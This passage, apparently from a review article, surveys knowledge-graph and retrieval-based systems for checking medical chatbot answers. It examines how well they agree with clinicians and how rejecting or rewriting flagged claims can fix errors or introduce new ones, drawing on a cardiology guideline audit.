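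Profiles that specialists wrote worked only slightly better than the extracted ones (0.71 versus 0.68 for updating diagnoses). Writing the profiles automatically may therefore be practical, but Cao and Chen still consider physician review necessary and have tested the method only on lung disease.

### Adding the patient's record

A general medical graph has no entries for individual people. Making it larger would not help, because the facts that a particular woman has asthma or took propranolol yesterday exist only in her medical record or in what she tells the chatbot.

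*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that joins a patient's record to a general graph. One example claim is that a patient was given a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels. The record lists nitroprusside but doesn't contain the word "vasodilator". The graph supplies the fact that nitroprusside is a vasodilator, so the two together support the claim.

DOSSIER first links the medical terms in the claim to UMLS. A language model then writes a database query that combines the patient's tables with 7.3 million relationships from SemMedDB, a graph that software extracted from research abstracts. The model receives the table and column names but none of the patient's data. The hospital's computer runs the query, and a doctor can inspect the rows it returns.

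The researchers generated 4,250 claims about 100 hospital admissions from 20 templates and tested DOSSIER on them. With Claude 2, a model from 2023, adding the graph raised DOSSIER's accuracy from 55.0 to 63.1 percent. Adding a separate step for linking medical terms (entity linking) raised it by more, to 75.1 percent.

DOSSIER also handles missing data inconsistently. Suppose the claim is that a patient received a vasodilator at least twice. If the query finds no doses, the verdict is "not enough information", because the record may be incomplete. If it finds one dose, the verdict is "false", although the record could be incomplete in this case too.

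*CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate graph from each patient's record and uses it to check discharge summaries, the documents that hospitals write when patients leave. For each sentence, the system retrieves related entries from the graph, and a language model assigns one of four grades: explicit support, indirect support, no support or contradiction. For example, long-term use of metformin is only indirect support for the statement that a patient has diabetes, because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions.

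A patient's own graph can hold details that most medical graphs lack. CuraView looks for errors such as a daily aspirin dose changed from 81 to 325 mg, or "no history of diabetes" changed to "history of diabetes". To test it, Ye and colleagues inserted errors like these into summaries for 50 patients, which had 1,103 sentences in total. The best version found 90.9 percent of the contradictions, and 76.5 percent of its contradiction flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.831.

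That version trained on errors made by the same program as the test errors, so it may do worse on the mistakes that chatbots actually make. Its advantage over other methods seems to come mostly from training. It scored 0.823 on contradictions and unsupported statements combined, while two methods without a patient graph scored 0.639 and 0.631. But those two methods used a different language model, Qwen3-Plus, and CuraView scored only 0.658 with that model.

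CuraView tests whether a summary matches the patient's record, not whether the treatment was sensible. If a doctor prescribed propranolol to a patient with asthma, a summary that accurately reported the prescription would pass. Ye and colleagues excluded discharge instructions from their test because advice is harder to check against a record, and they suggest adding medical graphs and guidelines to cover such advice. DOSSIER combines a record with a graph, but its tests covered statements about what had happened to patients, not advice about what they should take.

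### Which errors remain

The methods above cover different parts of the problem, and several work only in settings where someone already knows the correct answer.

| Error | What can help to expose it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact left out | Obligations, as in VeriDx | Each disease needs a reviewed profile |
| Facts about different things joined | A score that accounts for ambiguous names, such as D-FActScore | Chiang and Lee designed it for entities that share a name, not for different drugs in one class |
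| A general rule applied to the wrong patient | The patient's record joined to a medical graph, as in DOSSIER | The record may be incomplete or unavailable |
| An association turned into a cause | Trial results, or a graph that separates causes from associations | None of these systems tests specifically for this error |
| A right conclusion with a false reason | A reference chain, as in VeriLLMed or MedCEG | Building the chain requires the correct answer |
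| An early error that later steps inherit | A separate label for each step, as in PULSE | Later steps can pass unless the checker tracks what they depend on |

The niacin example would be difficult for all of them. FactReasoner could reject the claim that niacin prevents heart attacks if its search found one of the trials. But if the answer said only that niacin raises HDL and that people with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, it would contain no false claim to reject, and the reader would still conclude that niacin prevents heart attacks.

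A checker would catch the careful reply about propranolol only if it took asthma from the woman's question, found the contraindication and treated the missing warning as an error. VeriDx comes closest because it reads the patient's case and its profiles include constraints on treatment. But those profiles describe diseases, not drugs, and with GPT-5.5 the score for treatment plans rose only from 0.61 to 0.66.

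## How well do knowledge-graph checkers agree with experts?

FAITH has the best evidence of agreement with doctors. Its score for a whole answer tends to rise and fall with doctors' ratings, but it is not as good at finding the claim they consider wrong.

### FAITH's scores and the clinicians' ratings

Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians in the UK, each with a medical degree and at least five years of practice. For 16 multiple-choice exam questions, the clinicians rated answers from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o or the official answer key. Each clinician scored five answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance and potential harm, and added an overall score. Each answer received ratings from at least two clinicians. Agreement between the clinicians, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

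FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, so they account for about half of the variation in those ratings. This was the highest correlation of any automatic method in the study. BLEU-4, the word-matching score, reached only 0.081.

The figure is uncertain because the study was small. Twenty clinicians each rated five answers, for a total of 100 ratings, but these covered at most 48 different answers, one from each of three sources for each of 16 questions. With 48 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.51 to 0.82.

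A checker may agree with the clinicians partly because it can tell the three sources apart. The clinicians rated the official answers highest, GPT-4o's second and Llama 3.1's lowest. A checker that scored the sources in that order would correlate with the ratings even if it detected no errors. Calculating the correlation separately for each source would show how much of the agreement comes from this.

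The result of a second test is harder to explain in this way. FactPICO contains expert assessments of 345 clinical trial summaries written by Alpaca, Llama-2 and GPT-4. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' assessments, again the highest of the methods compared. The experts preferred the summaries by Alpaca, a much smaller model than GPT-4, so FAITH could not have done well just by favouring the most capable model. But FAITH compares claims with a medical graph, not with the trial report, so if a trial found that a standard drug did not work, a summary that wrongly reported a benefit could still score well.

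The paraphrase test described earlier, in which FAITH's scores barely changed, measures stability rather than agreement with experts. A checker that wrongly approved propranolol for asthma in all ten versions of an answer would still count as stable.

### Finding the wrong claim

Zhou and colleagues asked clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each answer they scored below 5 for factuality, then tested whether FAITH picked out the same claim. Its precision was 0.65 and its recall 0.59, for an F1 score of 0.62. For every 100 claims the clinicians marked, FAITH picked out 59, along with about 32 they hadn't marked.

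Some of those 32 may have been wrong too, because the clinicians marked only one claim per answer, using their judgement about which error was worst. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried a looser test and found that the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6 percent of cases. This result is less impressive if the answers were short, since five claims picked at random would include the marked one half the time in an answer with ten claims and 71 percent of the time in an answer with seven.

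A reviewer could use FAITH to decide which claims to read first. Reading only the claims it flags would be risky, because it missed about four in ten of the errors that clinicians considered worst.

The study also provides little evidence about answers that involve several steps of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues left out clinical decision-making because the advanced reasoning it requires could have confounded a test of factual accuracy. This made the results easier to interpret, but it excluded questions like the one from the woman with asthma, where the checker has to apply a fact about a drug to a particular patient. Zhou and colleagues published the study in March 2026, but the clinicians rated answers from 2024 models, and newer models may make different kinds of mistakes.

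### TripleCheck on SciFact

When González and colleagues tested TripleCheck on SciFact, they had to combine its verdicts on several triples into one label for each claim. They marked a claim "refuted" if any triple was contradicted. Otherwise, they marked it "not enough information" unless the supplied text supported every triple. Support from the graph alone was not enough.

One SciFact claim is that DMRT1 is a sex-determining gene and that a DNA region called MHM regulates it. TripleCheck splits this into two triples. If the abstract supports the first and does not mention the second, the label is "not enough information", even if the graph supports both. Under this rule, the graph can help to refute a claim but can never make it "supported".

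The table compares TripleCheck with four small entailment models on SciFact's development set. None of the five systems had trained on SciFact.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, with general and medical entailment training | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa, with general and medical entailment training | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| TripleCheck | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PubMedBERT, with general entailment training only | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
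| DeBERTa, with general entailment training only | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

González and colleagues call TripleCheck's performance competitive and say they prioritized transparency over the highest possible score. But two older, much smaller models did better without a graph. Training on medical entailment examples made a large difference, raising PubMedBERT's score by 0.16 and DeBERTa's by 0.34.

The comparison doesn't show whether the graph helped TripleCheck, because it doesn't include a version of TripleCheck without the graph. The rule also removes one of the system's main advantages, which is that it can recognise a true claim even when the supplied text doesn't support it. On SciFact, marking such a claim as true counts as an error.

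### High accuracy, few contradictions found

MedRAGChecker's text component agreed with GPT-4.1's labels on 87.4 percent of claims, but the scores for the separate verdicts are much less encouraging. The table shows Ji and colleagues' results for each small model and for the combination the system normally uses.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, supported | F1, unverified | F1, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
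| Med-Qwen2-7B | 83.7 | 40.1 | 94.9 | 42.4 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 85.6 | 50.3 | 94.5 | 27.3 |
| Meditron3-8B | 81.2 | 46.3 | 92.9 | 23.4 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 84.5 | 34.1 | 97.2 | 53.1 |
| Combined | 87.4 | 52.8 | 95.0 | 41.3 |

Because contradictions are rare, a checker can have high accuracy even if it is poor at detecting them. Suppose that 46 of 1,000 claims are contradicted, and the checker flags 46 claims but is right about only 19 of them. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 41.3 percent. It has missed 27 contradictions and raised 27 false alarms, but with only 54 mistakes in 1,000 claims, its accuracy is still 94.6 percent.

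The combined model's accuracy and F1 scores imply that "unverified" made up between 82 and 86 percent of the labels, averaged over the checker's labels and GPT-4.1's. A checker that marked every claim as unverified would probably be almost as accurate, but it would never find an error. In the January results for claims matched to DRKG, GPT-4.1 left only 8 to 38 percent unverified. The text component would probably be less accurate on claims like those, since it does worst on the other two verdicts.

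The paper's overall F1 scores are unreliable because they don't equal the averages of the three scores in each row. Ji and colleagues recommend Med42-Llama3-8B to anyone who can run only one model, partly because it has the highest overall F1 score, 67.3, but its three scores average 57.4. Its F1 on contradictions is also about half that of PMC-LLaMA-13B, so someone who mainly wanted to catch dangerous claims might choose another model.

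### Grading a checker against its teacher

GPT-4.1 also supplied the labels used to train the small models, so the test measures how well they imitate GPT-4.1, not how often they are right. If GPT-4.1 wrongly labels the claim that propranolol is safe in asthma as supported by a passage about beta-blockers, a small model gains a point for repeating the mistake and loses one for correcting it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1's labels may contain systematic errors and that their conclusions depend on the choice of teacher model.

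The choice matters much more for some questions than for others. The table gives the full results of the comparison with GPT-4o mentioned earlier.

| Questions | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 96.2% | 0.84 |
| MedQuAD (US government health websites) | 91.9% | 0.74 |
| LiveQA (questions from the public) | 68.9% | 0.53 |
| MedRedQA (questions from Reddit) | 32.1% | 0.13 |

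Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o agreed on only 32.1 percent of the MedRedQA claims, so a small model that copied GPT-4.1 perfectly would agree with GPT-4o at the same rate. Chance alone would produce about 22 percent agreement, which gives a kappa of (0.321 − 0.22) ÷ 0.78 = 0.13. Agreement was lowest on questions from the public, which are the closest to what a patient would ask a chatbot.

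Ji and colleagues also compared MedRAGChecker's scores with human ratings of answers to 100 questions. The two raters were graduate students with biomedical or health training, not practising clinicians. The share of an answer's claims that the system marked as supported had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the raters' correctness scores. The raters agreed only weakly with each other on correctness (kappa 0.32). They differed by at least two points on 34 items, and in 18 of these they disagreed about whether a partial answer to a question with several parts counted as correct.

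The share of contradicted claims had a correlation of 0.23 with correctness, which would mean that answers with more contradicted claims tended to be more correct. A minus sign may be missing from the paper, but even then the relationship would be weak.

### Does a graph help a strong model?

The most useful test would have a strong language model check finished medical answers, first with literature search alone and then with a knowledge graph added. Clinicians would judge how many real errors it found with each setup. No such study seems to have appeared in 2026, but several have addressed parts of the question.

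#### Checking with literature search

In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) asked two small Gemini models to check 100 SciFact claims without a graph. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Evidence | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 59 |
| One PubMed search with the words of the claim | 53 | 49 |
| PubMed searches that the model wrote itself | 62 | 62 |
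| The abstracts on which SciFact's labels depend | 86 | 79 |

When given the right abstracts, the models reached F1 scores of 86 and 79 out of 100, compared with TripleCheck's 70. The comparison is rough because Saglain used newer models and a third of the development set, but it suggests that a small current model can judge supplied text well without a graph.

Finding the text was much harder. Searching with the words of the claim found a relevant SciFact abstract for only 6 percent of the claims that had one. The models' own searches raised this to about 20 percent, but the gain in correct labels was too small to be statistically reliable. The models often stopped after one search, though they could have made four. Some apparent errors may have been reasonable, because SciFact's labels refer to particular abstracts and the models searched all of PubMed.

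A knowledge graph might help by finding evidence instead of judging it. TripleCheck already uses its graph to find documents that mention both entities in a claim, but González and colleagues did not test that step separately.

Search also made the models' citations more relevant. Without search, the models cited 335 PubMed entries. Of these, 327 existed, but another language model judged only three of the existing entries relevant to the claim. With search, 67 percent of the models' citations were relevant.

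Retrieving more text does not always improve a checker's verdict. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) compared several kinds of text-based checker on claims from five biomedical and health sources. Searching PubMed helped on SciFact and PubMedQA but could distract models on broader public-health claims. Biomedical classifiers gave the best verdicts, but they did not write out evidence for a reader, which language models can do. This fits the SciFact results above, where a small model with medical training beat TripleCheck.

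#### Evidence against adding a public graph

*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested whether PrimeKG helped four OpenAI models answer medical exam questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the graph queries, and each model received the results before answering. A separate test used a graph of invented diseases and drugs that no model could have learned about in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

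| Model | Exam, alone | Exam, with PrimeKG | Invented facts, alone | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

PrimeKG made no clear difference to any model's exam score, even though 82 percent of the graph queries returned something. A simpler method of looking up triples changed scores by −3.4 to +0.7 points. The margins of error were 4 to 7 points, so the test could have missed a small benefit. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru developed the graph database used in the test, so they had little reason to want this result.

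On the invented facts, the graph raised accuracy from roughly the level of guessing to almost 100 percent. In another test with new facts, giving the model the source text worked just as well, so the new information mattered more than its format.

Even a recent drug may not be entirely new to a model, because its name can contain clues to its use. Largely because of such clues, the models chose the correct use for 13 drugs approved in 2026 about 84 percent of the time without help. They failed on pivekimab sunirine, a drug for a rare blood cancer, because its name contains no such clue. A graph lookup supplied the right answer.

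These tests measured how well questions were answered, not how well finished answers were checked. A model can write a false claim even if it would get the same fact right when asked directly. A graph could expose the mistake, but so might a second call to the same model. If a public graph mostly repeats facts the model can already give correctly, it may be useful to a checker mainly as a fixed record that a doctor can inspect.

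#### Evidence in favour of graphs

Graphs do better when a question requires many connected facts. In *Weaving Multi-Source Evidence for Biomedical Reasoning*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 10,045 questions that require a model to combine several biomedical relations. In some, the model must count all the diseases that fit a four-step pattern linking, for example, a part of the body to a gene, a disease and a drug. Their system, BioWeave, combines paths from graphs with documents and web pages, then checks whether the evidence supports each answer. It scored 10.5 percent higher overall than ToG-2, an earlier system that also combines graphs with text. With BioWeave, the small model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as GPT-4-Turbo, a much larger model from 2023.

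However, the questions favour this approach because Tan and colleagues built them from Monarch and SPOKE, two graphs that BioWeave also uses. The graphs might not contain the answer to a patient's question. Like the exam test, this one measured answering questions rather than checking finished answers.

KG-Guard, the graph neural network described earlier, was tested on general-knowledge questions, not medical ones. It beat GPT-5-mini by 22.8 F1 points on one dataset and came within 1.2 points of the best detector on two others. GPT-5-mini had the same graph as KG-Guard, so the result shows that a trained graph network can use a graph better than a language model can, but not how well GPT-5-mini would have done with literature search instead.

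Graphs of patients' records have a clearer advantage in principle, because a model cannot have learned a private record in training. Ye and colleagues found that the design of the graph mattered for CuraView, their checker for discharge summaries. Building the graphs with instructions written for medical records cut the average graph from 240 entities to 58 and joined seven separate pieces into one. This raised the F1 score for detecting errors by 43 percent compared with graphs built without those instructions.

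A medical graph could also contain facts that a literature search would miss. *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph* (2026) describes OptimusKG, which includes experimental data that few published papers discuss yet. The researchers used PaperQA3, an AI system that searches scientific papers, to look for evidence for relations in the graph and for 1,000 false relations. It found no support for 83.4 percent of the false relations, very strong support for 1.4 percent, and weaker support for the remaining 15 percent or so. A checker that accepted any supporting paper could therefore approve many false claims.

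## What happens when a flagged claim is rejected or rewritten?

A flag protects the patient only if a person or program acts on it. A system can show the flag to the reader, withhold the answer, retrieve more evidence and answer again, or delete or rewrite the claim. The table shows how each action could affect the woman with asthma when the flag is right and when it is wrong.

| Response | Correct flag on "propranolol suits you" | Mistaken flag on "avoid propranolol if you have asthma" |
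|---|---|---|
| Show the flag | She sees that the claim is doubtful | She may ignore a good warning |
| Withhold the answer | She has to ask someone else | She loses the warning |
| Retrieve evidence and answer again | The new answer may mention asthma | The new answer may omit the warning |
| Delete the claim | Two true statements remain, which she may still read as a yes | The warning disappears |
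| Rewrite the claim | The answer may now warn her | The warning may become reassurance |

Showing the flag leaves the answer unchanged, so a doctor can compare it with the evidence, but a patient may not be able to tell which is right.

### Refusing or retrieving

Zhou and colleagues used FAITH's scores to decide when to intervene in GPT-4o's answers to medical exam questions. They selected the lowest-scoring 5 to 50 percent of answers. In one test, the system withheld these answers. In another, it retrieved relevant information from the medical graph to help GPT-4o answer. Both interventions raised accuracy and the average FAITH score. FAITH's scores were a better basis for withholding answers than the model's own uncertainty.

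The rise in FAITH's score is weak evidence, because removing the lowest-scoring answers always raises the average of the rest. Accuracy is a more independent measure, but it doesn't count the correct answers that a system withholds. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the system withholds 20, of which eight are wrong. Accuracy among the remaining answers rises from 80 to 85 percent, but 12 people lose a correct answer.

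Retrieving more evidence can help the generator correct its answer. Doing this only for low-scoring answers takes less computation than doing it for every question, and avoids adding distracting material to answers that are already good. However, a dangerous answer with a high average score would get no extra evidence.

### How KGR rewrites an answer

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, introduced KGR, an early system for correcting finished answers with a knowledge graph. It works in five steps:

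1. A language model lists the factual claims in a draft answer.
2. The model picks out the important entities, and the system retrieves the triples around them from Wikidata, a public general-knowledge graph.
3. The system divides the triples into batches, and the model selects the relevant ones from each.
4. The model compares each claim with those triples and suggests corrections.
5. The model rewrites the draft using the suggestions. The system can then repeat the process.

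ChatGPT was asked which region has as its capital the city where Alex Shevelev died. It answered that he died in Moscow and that "it is the capital of the Central Federal District". Wikidata listed Rome as his place of death, so KGR replaced Moscow with Rome. But KGR kept the next sentence, which was true of Moscow but not of Rome. In a second round, KGR found that Rome is the capital of Lazio and corrected the answer.

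The table gives F1 scores with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 50 questions from each dataset.

| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer without retrieval | 46.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 |
| Rewriting with web evidence (CRITIC) | 46.7 | 54.0 | 38.9 |
| Graph facts supplied before answering | 62.0 | 51.7 | 31.9 |
| KGR | 57.6 | 60.2 | 47.2 |

Supplying facts beforehand worked best on Simple Question, where one fact is enough. KGR did better on the other two sets, which include questions with several steps. A search based only on the question about Shevelev would find his entries but might not look up Rome, which the question doesn't mention. But with only 50 questions per set, small differences could be due to chance.

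Most of KGR's failures came from choosing the wrong entities or triples. On Mintaka, only 45 percent of the entities it picked were relevant, and it found 60 percent of the entities it needed. Extra rounds made little difference on HotpotQA because KGR fixed most errors in the first round. CRITIC tended to get worse over several rounds as its web searches returned different evidence.

*Position* (2026), an overview of how graphs can help language models, lists later systems that use a similar loop. *KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies revision to medicine, but it revises triples that a model writes before it answers. The system keeps a triple if it can't match one of its entities to the graph, since the graph may be incomplete. If it matches both entities and a trained language model classifies the triple as false, the system rejects the triple and tries to revise it. Allowing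 more rounds of revision gave no consistent benefit. With Llama 3.1 on the hardest diagnostic questions, accuracy was 40.9 percent with one round, 34.2 percent with two and 44.7 percent with three.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting?

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways of changing a rejected claim. They used 916 non-medical answers that a detector had flagged, and checked each claim against the source text. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the system tried a simpler option or deleted the claim. The last column gives Llama-3.1-70B's judgements.

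| Response | Claims kept, including edited ones | Answers judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the answer alone | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deleting a flagged claim can also remove supported information, though deletion looks best if the only aim is to reduce unsupported content. In one deleted claim, that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", only the date lacked support. Rewriting the claim kept the possible prison term. Replacing a claim could lose its meaning, as when a sentence about a restaurant's menu replaced one about its atmosphere. In medicine, deletion could remove a warning along with one wrong detail.

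The checker rejected too many claims. Of the rejected claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare with human annotations, only 40 percent contained an error. The system also edited 83.5 percent of the answers in which people had marked no errors. Three language models used as judges ranked the methods in the same order, but their estimates of the improvement varied widely.

Even a correct flag helps only if the generator can use it. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) showed four models the flagged claims from their own clinical answers and asked them to try again. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of claims that contradicted medical references fell by 53 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, did not measurably reduce any type of error. It removed most of the self-contradictions it was shown but introduced new ones at about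 twice the rate of the other models.

Some systems also check the rewrite. *Med-HEAL* (2026) describes a medical system that keeps the original answer if a second check finds more errors in the revision. Both checks use similar prompts, so they may miss the same errors. Vladika and colleagues recheck each rewritten claim for up to three rounds, then have a model work the corrected claims into the full answer. No check follows this last step, so any error it introduces would go unnoticed.

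### The cardiology audit

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on correction, though it checked claims against structured records of medical guidelines, not a knowledge graph. The study examined every claim that the checker rejected on its first pass and a sample of those it accepted.

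For one study, researchers prepared 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), 100 describing patients from published case reports and 60 asking about specific facts. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared them with retrieved passages. If a passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer and the system checked it again, for up to three rounds of correction. The checker didn't verify statements about individual patients, because guidelines, like general medical graphs, don't contain that information.

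The researchers tested four retrieval set-ups and ran each three times, producing 1,920 final answers. One set-up kept whole guideline tables together, and the others split many of them into separate recommendations or rows. Two set-ups also limited the search to the relevant guideline or section, which the researchers knew in advance. A chatbot would have to work out the relevant guideline or section from the patient's question.

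| Retrieval set-up | Flags | Real errors | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Split tables | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Split tables, relevant guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Split tables, relevant section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

#### What the 606 flags contained

Many of the 606 flags concerned the same claim in different runs or set-ups, so the researchers also grouped them into 160 distinct claims.

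| Finding | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 284 | 59 |
| Checker error, where the claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
| Correct according to another source, with no direct conflict in the guideline records | 50 | 18 |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |

Only 47 percent of the flags identified a real error, so counting every flag as an error would give about twice as many errors as the checker actually found.

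The exact share of correct flags is uncertain. An internist reviewed all 62 claims that the researchers first labelled as real errors and confirmed 59, but the paper reports no similar review of the 75 labelled as checker errors. GPT-5.4, acting as a second checker, agreed with 113 of the 235 flags in that group. If all 113 were real errors, the share would rise to 66 percent.

The researchers did not count the 37 flags based on different guideline versions among the 284 real errors, but they did count three version mismatches as real errors in the final answers. A doctor may want to know that an answer follows an outdated guideline, even though the generator did not invent the claim.

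Most of the 59 confirmed errors were small but potentially important changes to real guidance. In 25, a number such as a dose or threshold was wrong. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of the advice, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, and six applied advice to the wrong population. The other six cited part of a guideline for something that part did not contain.

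#### One run or three?

A single run found between 35.6 and 41.2 percent of the 59 known errors, depending on the retrieval set-up. Combining three runs raised this to between 71 and 80 percent. Only about 12 percent of the errors that a set-up found appeared in all three of its runs.

These figures overstate recall in one respect, because the 59 errors include only those that at least one run flagged. This is also why the four set-ups together found all 59.

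The results may also understate how well the checker performed on each answer. Masimov and colleagues seem to have generated a new answer to each question in every run, so some errors may be absent from a run because GPT-5.4 didn't make them that time. The results don't establish how much a hospital would gain by checking the same answer three times.

#### How correction created errors

Correction fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors and weakened another eight into more defensible statements. But it also made 15 true claims false, because the checker wrongly rejected them and GPT-5.4 changed them to satisfy the objections. Correction also introduced new errors into four of the 59 claims that were already wrong.

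Other claims lost information without becoming false. The system weakened 17 claims it had rejected by mistake, and 11 of the 18 claims that were correct according to another source. A claim can become vague enough to pass the check, even though the original was more useful.

Between 85.2 and 95.1 percent of the correction loops ended with no rejected claims. A loop can also end this way when the checker accepts a false rewrite, so some of the final answers may still be wrong.

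After correction, the checker still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. The audit found that 49 were genuine errors and the other 27 were correct claims rejected by mistake. Of the 49 errors, 26 were original errors the system had failed to fix, and 17 came from correction. The rest were three version mismatches and three new errors.

### Were only 1.7 percent of final answers wrong?

In the paper's headline result, 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7 percent, contained a genuine error. But this counts only errors that the checker still rejected at the end, so an answer with a false claim that the checker accepted could count as clean.

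The paper reports that correction made 44 flagged claims wrong, while 17 such errors were still flagged in the final answers. Some of the difference may be false rewrites that the checker accepted.

Errors fell about sixfold, from 284 to the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers. This leaves out errors that the checker accepted. Masimov and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 erroneous claims with 32 answers that contained errors.

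#### The errors that the checker accepted

To estimate how many errors the checker missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Five were wrong. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that the second checker had rejected from a larger sample of 300. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274, with a 95 percent interval of 95 to 963 errors.

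These errors can be compared with the 284 that the checker caught only if both counts come from the same stage. The 284 come from the first pass, as do the 100 reviewed claims. The paper does not state the stage for the 14,274, but they average 7.4 per answer, which fits a single pass over an answer of six or seven sentences. On that assumption, the checker's recall was

284 ÷ (284 + 452) = 39 percent.

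Recall would be 23 percent with 963 missed errors and 75 percent with 95. By the central estimate, the checker missed about three errors for every two it caught. All the reviewed claims had the verdict "supported", so the estimate may not apply to claims the checker left unverified.

The effect on final answers could be large, because the generator had instructions not to change accepted claims. If 3.2 percent of the 7.4 accepted claims in each answer were wrong, and errors occurred independently, about 21 percent of answers would contain at least one error, with an interval of about 5 to 40 percent. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would lower these figures, but the 1.7 percent is best read as a minimum.

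The five errors the internist found were small deviations rather than inventions. Two answers, for example, gave a threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The researchers suggest that a program comparing numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five.

### Repeated runs, second checkers and human review

Checking an answer several times can find more errors but also produce more false alarms, so rewriting every claim that any run rejected would put more true claims at risk. When all four retrieval set-ups flagged a distinct claim, it was a real error 56 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when only one did. Repeated flags could therefore help a reviewer decide which claims to read first, but even 56 percent is too low to justify automatic rewriting.

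Repetition cost about 1.7 US cents per question, per set-up, per run. Investigating the extra false alarms would probably cost much more in staff time.

The second checker agreed with 96 percent of the sampled acceptances but only 63 percent of the rejections. Overall agreement was 74.2 percent, with a moderate kappa of 0.505. The effect of combining the two checkers depends on the rule used to combine them.

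If the system rewrote a claim only when both checkers rejected it, flags would fall from 606 to 383, of which 234 would be real errors. The share of correct flags would rise from 47 to 61 percent. This rule would protect some true claims, but the system would still rewrite others and would miss 50 errors that the first checker had caught.

A person could instead review claims that the first checker accepted and the second rejected. Three of the 11 such claims in the blind review were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. Scaling up to all 14,274 accepted claims suggests that a reviewer would read about 520 disputed claims and find about 140 errors, or a third of those the first checker missed. The reviewer would find errors much faster than by reading claims at random, but about 310 errors would remain among the claims that neither checker rejected. These estimates rest on only five errors.

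The same model wrote the answers and did the second check, so it may have accepted some of its own mistakes. A different model might find more of them.

### Which lessons apply to graphs?

A system that automatically rewrites flagged claims can turn true claims into false ones when the flags are mistaken. A graph checker can flag a true claim because the graph is missing a relation. A safer system would rewrite a claim only when the graph explicitly contradicts it, and would send other doubtful claims to a reviewer.

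The exact error rates from the cardiology study do not transfer to graph checkers, because its checker interpreted passages, while a graph checker also depends on entity linking and the graph's coverage. Looking up the same triple in an unchanged graph always gives the same result, so repeating a check would mainly help with steps that use a language model, such as extracting claims.

Of the 59 errors confirmed in the audit, 53 concerned numbers, the strength or logic of advice, recommendation grades or populations, which plain triples tend to leave out. The guideline records had many of these details, along with the source and version, but the checker still seems to have missed more errors than it caught.
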